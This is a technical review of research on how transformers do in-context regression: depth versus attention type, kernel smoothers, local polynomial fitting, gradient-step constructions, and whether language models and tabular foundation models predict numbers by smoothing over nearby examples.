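Goel and colleagues trained transformers with one, three and six layers on noise-free linear functions of five variables, with ten examples per prompt and five random seeds per model. They divided the squared error by five, so a model that always predicts zero would score about 1.

| Layers | Softmax attention | Squared-ReLU attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.743 |
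| 3 | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

Depth affects the error far more than the type of attention does. Going from one layer to six reduced the error by a factor of more than 20, while the uncertainty ranges of the two attention types overlapped at every depth.

Squared-ReLU attention is one of the fast variants that engineers call linear attention. It sets the negative entries of the keys and queries to zero, squares the rest, and divides the scores by their sum, so each head is a kernel smoother with a different kernel from softmax. Goel and colleagues also tried unmodified keys and queries, and even a six-layer model stayed near an error of 1. The division is probably the reason, since raw scores can be negative and their sum can come close to zero. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks without this division, and those learned well.

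The softmax models were also trained on more prompts (960,000, against 480,000 to 640,000 for the others) and had more parameters (13.7 to 17.6 million, against 0.8 to 4.75 million). The parameter gap is about 12.85 million at every depth, almost exactly the size of GPT-2's word embedding table at this width (50,257 words times 256 numbers). A regression model doesn't need that table, so the working parts of the models were probably about the same size.

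Goel and colleagues attribute the poor one-layer results to the limits of a single gradient step. That can't be the whole reason, because the best single step would score 0.375 on these tasks. The prompt format may explain the rest. If the models used the format of Garg and colleagues, each input and each label was a separate token, and one layer cannot attach the labels to their inputs before the query attends to them. A model that paired just one input with its label would score 0.8, which is close to both one-layer results.

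Three steps of gradient descent, with the step sizes that are best on average for these prompts, leave an error of 0.116. Both three-layer models had errors below 0.1, so they must compute something more effective than one plain gradient step per layer. The errors alone don't show what it is.

### When a later layer has something to add

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed deep linear attention on linear tasks. They found that depth helps only when the context is limited if every prompt has the same input covariance, but helps even with infinitely long context if the covariance changes from prompt to prompt. This fits the one-layer results of Zhang and colleagues, whose trained head stores a correction for one covariance in its weights. Several gradient steps can approach the least-squares answer for any covariance without a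 stored correction.

Stacked softmax heads can also take gradient steps. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) starts from the infinite-prompt limit, where a softmax head's output is a linear function of the query. Each layer then corrects the residuals, as in the construction of Cheng and colleagues. With K layers, the prediction approaches that of K gradient steps as the prompt grows.

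The proof assumes that the approximation is equally good at every position in the prompt and that each layer has a single step size. The step size is constant for Gaussian inputs, but for other stretched, symmetric distributions it varies with the length of the query. In Xu and Fang's architecture, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the first few residuals are based on very few examples.

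In a test with eight layers and a step size of 0.01, the construction closely matched eight gradient steps. This is an easy test because, if the inputs have variance 1, eight such steps move the prediction less than 8% of the way from zero to the right answer, so errors in the residuals hardly matter.

Depth can also help by letting the network choose what to compute next. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies this with linear tasks and a fixed limit on communication. Each layer can pass only a few numbers from the context to the rest of the network, such as a noisy measurement of the task vector's component in some direction. The paper compares one layer that passes M numbers at once with M layers that pass one number each.

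If the task vectors are Gaussian, the two do equally well. The uncertainty left after measuring one component of a Gaussian vector doesn't depend on the measured value, so the first result gives no reason to change the second measurement, and the best M directions can all be chosen in advance.

Raj and Reddy then built a set of tasks for which the order does matter. They arranged 255 coordinates as the branching points of an eight-level binary tree with 256 endpoints. Each endpoint corresponds to a task vector that is nonzero only at the branching points on the path to that endpoint. The sign of each nonzero coordinate gives the direction of the next turn, and the coordinates shrink further down the tree.

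A deep model can measure the first coordinate, read its sign, and measure the correct coordinate on the next level. A one-layer model has to fix its measurements before the path is known. It can measure the sum of all the coordinates on a level, but only one of them is nonzero, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise. At Raj and Reddy's noise level, the one-layer strategy loses the signal about 2.8 levels down, and the step-by-step strategy loses it about 5.6 levels down.

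Trained models mostly matched this prediction. On Gaussian tasks, depth made no difference. On tree tasks, the deep model had a lower error than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find, but a higher error than the step-by-step strategy. These models used linear attention, but Raj and Reddy report that depth also helps with softmax.

### Fitting a local polynomial

The deep linear-attention network in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* fits a small polynomial around the query by minimizing

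(1/n) Σᵢ K((xᵢ − q)/h) · (yᵢ − w·P(xᵢ − q))²

Here P lists the polynomial terms in the offset xᵢ − q, starting with the constant 1, and K is a weight that falls to zero at the edge of a window of width h. Every term except the constant is zero at the query, so the prediction is the fitted constant.

The network finds this constant in three stages:

1. Three blocks, each a linear-attention layer followed by a fully connected layer, compute every context point's offset from the query and the square root of its weight.
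2. A further group of blocks, about log n of them, computes the polynomial terms and multiplies both the terms and the label by the square root of the weight.
3. About log n more blocks run gradient descent on the result, which is now an ordinary linear regression problem.

The weight in the first stage is the square of a piecewise linear function. A fully connected layer with ReLU units can compute that piecewise linear function exactly, so the attention layers do not have to produce a window.

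About log n gradient steps are enough because each step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. If each step halves the error, ten steps bring it below 1/1,000 of its starting value. Because the network's width doesn't depend on n, the parameter count grows only as log n. For functions of three variables with smoothness α = 3, for example, each token needs 51 numbers.

This is how the network reaches the best possible rate for smooth functions. The same approach works with softmax attention, because two softmax layers followed by about log n fully connected layers can approximate one linear-attention layer. This raises the total depth to about log² n. So one network can use both a distance-weighted window and gradient descent, with either kind of attention.

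The theorem about trained networks applies to the network with the lowest training loss, or one whose loss is nearly as low. It does not establish whether gradient descent would find such a network.

In a simulation, a 12-layer linear-attention network learned random smooth functions of three variables from prompts of 15 to 35 examples. It had a lower error than a local cubic fit whose window and penalty were chosen separately by cross-validation. But the cubic fit has 20 coefficients, which is a lot for so few examples, and the network could learn what typical functions in its training set look like. Training therefore found a good predictor, which may or may not be a local polynomial.

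### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

The best rate gets much worse as the dimension d grows, but data often have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. A point on a globe has three coordinates, but its latitude and longitude are enough to locate it. A smooth surface like this is a manifold.

*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* gives an error bound for transformers whose inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Its transformer computes a kernel smoother exactly in five layers, with ReLU attention in the first four and softmax in the last. For Lipschitz functions, the part of the bound that depends only on prompt length n shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithms, where d is the dimension of the surface. If the inputs have 20 coordinates but lie on a two-dimensional surface, using 100 times as many examples reduces this part of the bound to about 10% of its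 previous value. If the rate depended on all 20 coordinates, the same increase would reduce it only to about 66%.

A kernel smoother benefits from this automatically because it uses only distances to nearby points. A small window contains far more points on a two-dimensional surface than it would if the same number were spread through 20 dimensions.

The other part of the bound, which depends on the training data, grows with n and shrinks only with the square root of the number of training tasks. For Lipschitz functions on a two-dimensional surface, the number of tasks has to grow faster than n³ before the prompt length determines the error. The local-polynomial construction, which has fewer parameters, needs only about √n training prompts for functions of two variables, again up to logarithms.

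Another experiment tested whether a transformer trained on smooth functions on an ordinary sphere behaves like a smoother, by comparing the attention scores in its last layer with a Gaussian kernel of distance. The average correlation fell from 0.86 with four examples to 0.75 with eight, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32.

This is weak evidence for a Gaussian smoother. The kernel's bandwidth was fixed rather than fitted, and any weights that fall with distance would correlate with the kernel. With only four examples, high correlations often arise by chance, and the average p-value in that case was 0.14. The scores also come only from the last layer, and they would look similar even if earlier layers had changed what that layer averages.

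### What a plain softmax average lacks

A single softmax head acts as a kernel smoother, which can predict poorly when all the context points lie on one side of the query. The local polynomial fixes this. Suppose the context contains (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on the line y = 2x. For a query at 2, the smoother correctly predicts 4 because the errors from the two neighbours cancel. For a query at 4, the right answer is 8, but the smoother cannot predict more than 6, because every y value in the context is too low and the errors cannot cancel.

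Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, propose an attention layer that fits a line around each query instead of averaging. For each query it finds a slope W and a constant by weighted least squares, using the same Gaussian weights as a smoother. The prediction is then

ŷ = Σᵢ sᵢ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) + W q

where the sᵢ are the ordinary softmax weights. The first part is a softmax average of the residuals from the line, and the second is a linear prediction. In the example W is 2, the residuals are all zero, and the prediction is 8 for any window width.

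The gain in accuracy comes from queries near the edge of the data. With a window of width h, roughly a fraction h of the queries are within h of the edge. The smoother's squared bias there is about h², so these queries add about h³ to the average error. Elsewhere, it is only about h⁴ for smooth functions. Balancing h³ against a variance of about 1/(nh^d) gives an error of order n^(−3/(d+3)). A local line removes the extra bias at the edge, so its error shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)). In five dimensions, ten times as many examples reduce the error to 42% with the smoother and to 36% with the local line. Zuo and colleagues prove both rates, and also that the error of a single global line never vanishes if the function is curved.

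The first experiment used layers with no trained weights. Each sequence had 1,024 points in 64 dimensions, divided into segments, each with its own linear function and region of the input space. Local linear attention had the lowest error once the function had changed. A method that fits one regression to the whole history did better than local linear attention in the first segment and worse afterwards. Softmax attention did not improve within a segment as more examples arrived.

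Part of that failure probably comes from the lack of training, because a softmax head needs a learned scale to make its window narrow in 64 dimensions. A second experiment therefore trained two-layer models, without fully connected layers, on prompts with shuffled examples from several such segments. Local linear attention again had the lowest error in every setting, and its lead was largest for short segments.

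These tasks suit local linear attention almost perfectly, since every function is linear within its own region. They show that averaging wastes information when the function has a slope. The local-polynomial construction proves that later softmax layers can correct this problem, so the tasks do not show that deep softmax transformers share it. Local linear attention makes the correction in one layer but requires considerably more computation than softmax.

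### What behaviour can reveal about mechanism

In *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024), Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues fixed all the key, query and value matrices of a transformer to the identity and replaced softmax with division by the sum of the absolute scores. They still trained the fully connected layers and the projections after attention. This simplified model did about as well as standard GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression, sparse linear regression, and learning small neural networks and decision trees in context. So good performance on these tasks is not evidence that a network has learned a particular key–query matrix.

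Abedsoltan and colleagues also distinguished two ways a model can improve. Context-scaling means its error falls as the prompt gets longer, and task-scaling means its error falls as the number of pretraining tasks grows. Transformers improved in both ways, while ordinary fully connected networks, which received the whole prompt as one list of numbers, improved only with more tasks.

Abedsoltan and colleagues computed a simple prediction from the context and gave it to the fully connected network along with the prompt. They used either the prediction of a single gradient step or the Hilbert estimate, a kernel smoother that weights a point at distance r by 1/r^d and so has no bandwidth to learn. For the three points on the circle, with d = 2, the Hilbert estimate is 1.28. With either addition, the network improved with longer prompts as well as with more tasks. An error that falls with prompt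 length is a sign that the network pools information across examples, but it does not show whether the network uses a smoother or a gradient step.

An even simpler model can reproduce the gradient step itself. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained kernel regression on whole prompts, using linear tasks from a small, fixed pool. This method has no attention or learned features. It compares a new prompt with every training prompt through a fixed similarity function.

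As the number of training prompts grows, the method learns more and more complicated polynomials of the numbers in the prompt. It first learns to predict with the average training task. It then learns terms of degree three, the products of a label, a context input and the query. For inputs with variance 1 and tasks that average to zero, the prediction at this stage is roughly

ŷ = (1/(n + d + 1)) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

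This is the same formula that Ahn and colleagues found for the best linear-attention head on noise-free tasks, so a model without attention can match the best single gradient step. However, learning these terms takes about n²d²/2 training prompts, or 320,000 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The resulting single step is also far less accurate than the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues.

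With many more training prompts, the method starts to memorize the pool. It moves towards an average of the training tasks' predictions, weighted by how well each task fits the context, with the softmax taken over tasks instead of examples. Linear attention cannot express this predictor, so Turnbull and Simon argue that theories based on linear attention cannot explain why some models generalize early in training but not later.

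Their account also made a correct prediction about real transformers. It implies that memorization depends on how far the pool of training tasks differs from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. When they adjusted the pool to remove the first difference that matters, a fourth-order statistic, the model stayed close to ridge regression throughout training. When they only reduced it to 30% of its usual size, the model memorized later than usual. These experiments show which function the transformer learns at each stage of training, but not how its layers compute it.

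Changing a network's internal values tests its mechanism more directly. Raj and Reddy did this with their tree tasks, where the keys in each layer determine what that layer measures. They recorded the network's keys for one prompt and inserted them into its computation for another prompt with a different task vector, starting at a chosen layer. The error rose sharply when the two tasks' paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement started in an early layer. It hardly changed when the paths separated near the bottom or the replacement started late. The network was therefore using earlier results to choose later measurements, as the step-by-step strategy requires. Repeating the test on a conventional linear-attention transformer gave the same kind of evidence.

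## Do large language models predict numbers the way a kernel smoother does?

When the inputs have one or two dimensions, the predictions of large language models look much like those of a kernel smoother or another method that relies on nearby examples. With more dimensions, no standard method reproduces them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing outputs, and very different computations can produce similar outputs.

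Language models also differ from the small transformers in the theory because they receive numbers as text. Their tokenizers split each number into tokens, often one per digit, so 39 and 40 are close in value but share no token. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) describes this as a known limitation, since neither the tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes how far apart two numbers are. An attention head can therefore smooth over numbers only if earlier layers have turned the digits into features that are similar for numbers close in value.

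### Learning random functions from a prompt

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The kernel of a Gaussian process sets how strongly a function's values at two points are correlated, and therefore how smooth the function is.

The test functions came from either a squared exponential kernel, which gives very smooth curves, or a Matérn ½ kernel, which gives jagged ones. Each kernel had a length scale of 1 or 8, where a larger value means slower variation. The functions had one to four input variables, each between 0 and 29. A prompt listed up to 49 example pairs as text, and the model completed the last one. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

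As the number of examples grew, Qwen-3's error generally approached that of Gaussian-process regression, which is Bayes-optimal with the right kernel. It stayed well below the error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest example. The 14B and 32B models had lower errors than the 8B model but did not differ significantly from each other.

Other model families did worse. Among Meta's Llama models, only the 70B version beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and only occasionally. Google's Gemma-3 models did better than Llama, while the Mistral models did very poorly. The smallest Llama model had errors well above 1 on functions whose values mostly lie within 0.1 of zero.

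Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is a low bar here. The functions and the label noise both have variance 0.001. Always answering zero, the average value of these functions, gives a mean absolute error of 0.036, and knowing the function exactly still gives 0.025 because of the noise. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise in its neighbour's label, so its error is 0.036 even when the neighbour sits right next to the query, and up to 0.050 when it is far away. The rule never does better than always answering zero. (The printed formula for this baseline omits a square root, which would put it below the error that noise alone causes. The plotted curves presumably include it.)

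Gaussian-process regression is a harder test, and matching it on functions of one variable is an achievement. Akata and colleagues also report no noticeable loss of accuracy with four variables, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With 49 examples spread over four dimensions, the nearest one is typically about 7 units from the query, and at that distance even the smoothest kernel in the study, as printed, gives a correlation of only about 5%. The examples then contain almost no information about the answer, so a model can match the best method by answering close to the average.

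### Do the models expect rough functions?

Akata and colleagues also tested which assumptions about the underlying function best match the models' predictions. They calculated the logarithm of the probability density that a Gaussian process would assign to each prediction after seeing the same examples, and compared these log-likelihoods across kernels.

For functions of one variable, predictions from Qwen-3, Llama and Gemma scored highest under the roughest kernel, even when the true functions were smooth. For three and four variables, Qwen-3's predictions scored highest under the smoothest kernel. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards rough functions in low dimensions and smooth ones in high dimensions, whereas people tend to expect smooth functions regardless of dimension.

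Both parts of this conclusion are uncertain. A rough kernel gives a broader range of plausible answers, so it penalizes misses less. When Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel, its predictions also scored much higher under the rough one. After they corrected for this effect, Qwen-3's predictions scored higher under smoother kernels in some cases. The predictions still fitted short length scales better than long ones, which is a remaining sign of a bias toward less predictable functions.

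The result in high dimensions has a similar problem. The Gaussian processes used for scoring had a variance of 1, a thousand times that of the functions. With four variables, the 14B model's predictions scored about −0.74 each under the smoothest kernel and −0.88 under the roughest. A prediction at the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1 scores −0.92. The scores are therefore about what any prediction near zero would get, and the smooth kernel probably scores higher only because its range of plausible answers is slightly narrower. Whether the true functions were smooth or rough also made no difference to these scores.

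Akata and colleagues then trained the models further on smooth functions of one variable, updating only a small set of added weights. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce the tokens of the right answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were numerically close to it. The table gives the average log-likelihood under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. Values closer to zero are better.

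| Model and test functions | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8B, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14B, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14B, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning improved the score in all four rows, while supervised training improved it in only one. The supplement labels the 14B supervised result on smooth functions a gain, but the values show a loss. With longer training, both methods brought the 8B model's errors on new functions closer to those of Gaussian-process regression.

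Further training therefore changes how these models predict, but it is less clear whether it changes which functions they expect. When Akata and colleagues repeated the experiment on an 8B Llama model, its predictions became more likely under every kernel. They think this is probably because its answers became less erratic.

### Fitting a kernel to a model's predictions

Earlier evidence for smoothing comes from a task without labels. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral models up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a distribution, then read off the probability each model assigned to every possible next number from 0 to 99.

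The classical method for this task is kernel density estimation, which places a bump on each observed number and averages the bumps. The denominator of a kernel smoother is also a sum of such bumps. Liu and colleagues fitted a version in which the bump's width h and shape s can vary. The bump's height at distance r from the observed number is proportional to exp(−|r/h|ˢ), so s = 2 gives a Gaussian, s = 1 a pointed exponential, and a very large s a flat box.

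For LLaMA-2 13B and a narrow Gaussian distribution, the fitted shape parameter rose from about 0.1 to about 1 as the prompt grew. The bumps were therefore sharp spikes with long tails, unlike the Gaussian bumps of an idealized softmax head. They also narrowed much faster than the standard rate of n^(−1/5), at which going from 10 to 200 numbers would reduce their width only to 55% of its earlier value.

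When Liu and colleagues mapped the distances between whole sequences of predictions, the LLaMA-2 models lay close to their fitted kernels but did not coincide with them. As controls, they fitted the same kernel to two known methods. It recovered ordinary Gaussian density estimation almost perfectly but failed on a Bayesian histogram, which counts the observations in each bin. Because the kernel cannot fit every method, its close fit to the language models is informative. However, it is more flexible than its two parameters suggest, because Liu and colleagues refitted both at every prompt length.

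The shrinking width also shows that a single head with fixed features would not be enough. The trained heads of Collins and colleagues used the same window for every prompt, whereas these models seem to narrow theirs as the prompt supplies more data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models contain "dispersive induction heads". An ordinary induction head raises the probability of tokens that followed the same text earlier in the prompt, and a dispersive one would also raise the probability of similar numbers. They did not look for such heads inside the models.

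### Local in two dimensions, unexplained in more

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with 252 versions of classical methods. Their tasks were classification, and the model worked without tools or code. (Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops models built for tables.)

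In the first test, Claude was given 60 labelled points in two dimensions and asked to label a grid of 400 more, in each of 20 tasks. The closest match, a Gaussian process, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, and the nearest-neighbour rule agreed on 91.0%. These results suggest that Claude's predictions depend on nearby points, but the difference of about two grid points per task is too small to show which local method they follow. A Qwen3 model also matched distance-based methods best.

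On 11 data sets that mostly had more columns, the best of the 252 methods matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions, and the top 30 all matched between 64.0% and 64.8%. Garnelo and Czarnecki also replaced some of each method's answers with the most common class, more often as the number of columns grew, but this raised the match rate by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Claude's accuracy also fell with more columns, even when the new columns were only mixtures of two original ones, while the accuracy of the classical methods, including nearest neighbours, stayed flat or rose. The difficulty of smoothing in many dimensions therefore doesn't explain Claude's failure. Neither does the length of the numbers, since rounding them to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.

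Asking Claude how it predicts did not help, because the rule it stated matched the data in only 6 of the 20 two-dimensional tasks. In 4 others, its predictions were mostly right but the rule it gave was wrong.

### Learning from the examples or remembering the data

A language model may already know the answers in a real data set, a possibility that random functions rule out. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) tried to separate this knowledge from learning in context, using three real data sets on graduate admissions, insurance costs and used-car prices. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B the data with real column names, with anonymous names, or with real names and random labels.

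Real column names helped most with 10 examples and made little difference with 100. When the labels were random, errors grew as the prompt got longer, so the models were learning from the labels. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes recognized the data from the numbers alone, but their evidence is indirect. Adding anonymous columns improved predictions, and the gains did not match how informative the columns were, except on the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen.

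Garnelo and Czarnecki found clearer evidence of memorization. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked Claude to classify rows from that class. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot name a class it has never seen, so all their classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two famous data sets, iris flowers and breast cancer. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) recounts similar findings by Bordt and colleagues, who got GPT-4 to write out the entire iris and wine data sets.

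Memory of particular tables doesn't fully explain language models' predictions, however. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five language models on 20 scientific data sets, six of which appeared after the models' training ended. They measured accuracy by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. With five examples, every language model had a higher median R² than the three best conventional methods. On each of the six new data sets, the median for the language models as a group was also higher than the median for the conventional methods.

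Column names supplied much of this advantage. They raised the median R² by 0.343 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. The gain nearly vanished when Ma and colleagues attached the names to the wrong columns. When examples contradicted the names, the predictions of four of the five models moved gradually towards the examples, roughly as they would under Bayesian updating. A kernel smoother that used only the numbers in the prompt would ignore the names, but a smoother over learned features could use them, for instance to decide which columns should count most towards similarity.

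A kernel smoother over the inputs alone makes the same prediction whatever order the examples come in, because it only adds up terms. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by label, however, the language models became less accurate, and the drop was steeper with 100 examples than with 10. Ascending labels raised the average prediction and descending labels lowered it. The models were therefore continuing a sequence as well as comparing inputs.

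### Tabular models with an explicit kernel

Tabular foundation models are transformers trained on many tables, often synthetic, to predict the labels of new rows from labelled rows in the prompt. They are the deployed models most similar to the small regression models in the theory, and they read numbers directly instead of as text. Memorization is less of a concern when the training tables are synthetic, but it can still occur. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) found moderate signs of it in 8 of 10 tasks after repeatedly fine-tuning such a model on the same data.

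Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, built a smoother into an existing tabular model called TabICL. Their method, KernelICL, replaces the model's final prediction layer with a weighted average of the training labels. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel, a dot-product kernel or the k nearest neighbours, applied to the features computed by the rest of the network. The training rows pass through the network a second time as if they were queries, so that identical rows get identical features. They fine-tuned the network on synthetic data and tested it on 55 real data sets with two classes.

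| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICL, one run | 83.05% |
| Same fine-tuning, ordinary prediction layer | 82.91% |
| KernelICL, dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| KernelICL, k nearest neighbours | 82.79% |

The network with the explicit average performs at most 0.12 percentage points worse than the same fine-tuned network with an ordinary layer, and the differences in rank are not statistically significant. Its predictions often average over many training rows. With the Gaussian kernel, the weight was spread over the equivalent of about 29% of them.

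The learned features matter much more than the choice of kernel. With a similar number of neighbours, nearest-neighbour prediction was about 5 points more accurate using the learned features than using the raw inputs. In one example from a diabetes data set, the model wrongly classified a 67-year-old as diabetic. The three neighbours shown had similar glucose levels, but one of them was 39 years old. Neighbours in the learned features can therefore be far from the query in some of the original columns.

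KernelICL shows that a transformer can end in a kernel average without losing much accuracy, but not that the original TabICL works this way. It also leaves open how the network reaches its answer. The earlier layers have already seen the training labels, so they could work out the likely class of the new row by any method and place that row near training rows of the same class. The final average would then only read out the result.

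### Looking inside the models

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similar accuracy can use different algorithms. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 had accuracies of 85.4% and 86.4% on 49 classification data sets, but their final steps were quite different. TabPFNv2's predictions closely follow a vote among the training rows, weighted by the attention in the tenth of its 12 layers. TabICLv2's follow a rule that averages the features of each class and picks the class with the closest average. Applying either rule to the other model lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points.

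Biloš and colleagues also changed the networks to check whether these rules mattered. In TabPFNv2, giving every training row equal attention in the tenth layer lowered accuracy to about that of always guessing the most common class.

The regression version of TabPFNv2 gives the most direct comparison with a kernel smoother. Across ten data sets, the correlation between the model's predictions and the attention-weighted average of the labels averaged 0.745. The model failed completely on one of them, and excluding it raises the average to 0.89. The largest attention weight on any row was about 0.26, compared with 0.925 in classification. The regression model therefore averages over more examples, as a smoother should when its labels are noisy.

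Averaging is only part of the computation. Making attention equal in the tenth layer lowered R² from 0.789 to 0.585, so the model kept much of its accuracy. When Biloš and colleagues instead disabled the fully connected part of a layer, R² fell to about zero. TabICLv2's regression version fits the smoothing account less well. Its attention is nearly uniform in every layer, and no simple rule reproduced its predictions.

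There is less comparable evidence for language models. Miftachov and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed a language model's predictions from its attention weights with high accuracy. Changing the attention temperature in Llama-2 also altered its answers, but that is consistent with several explanations. The weights of Qwen-3, Llama and Gemma are public, so researchers could give these models the random functions of Akata and colleagues and flatten attention one layer at a time. If a model smooths over the examples, flattening the layer that does the smoothing should move its predictions towards the plain average of the labels.
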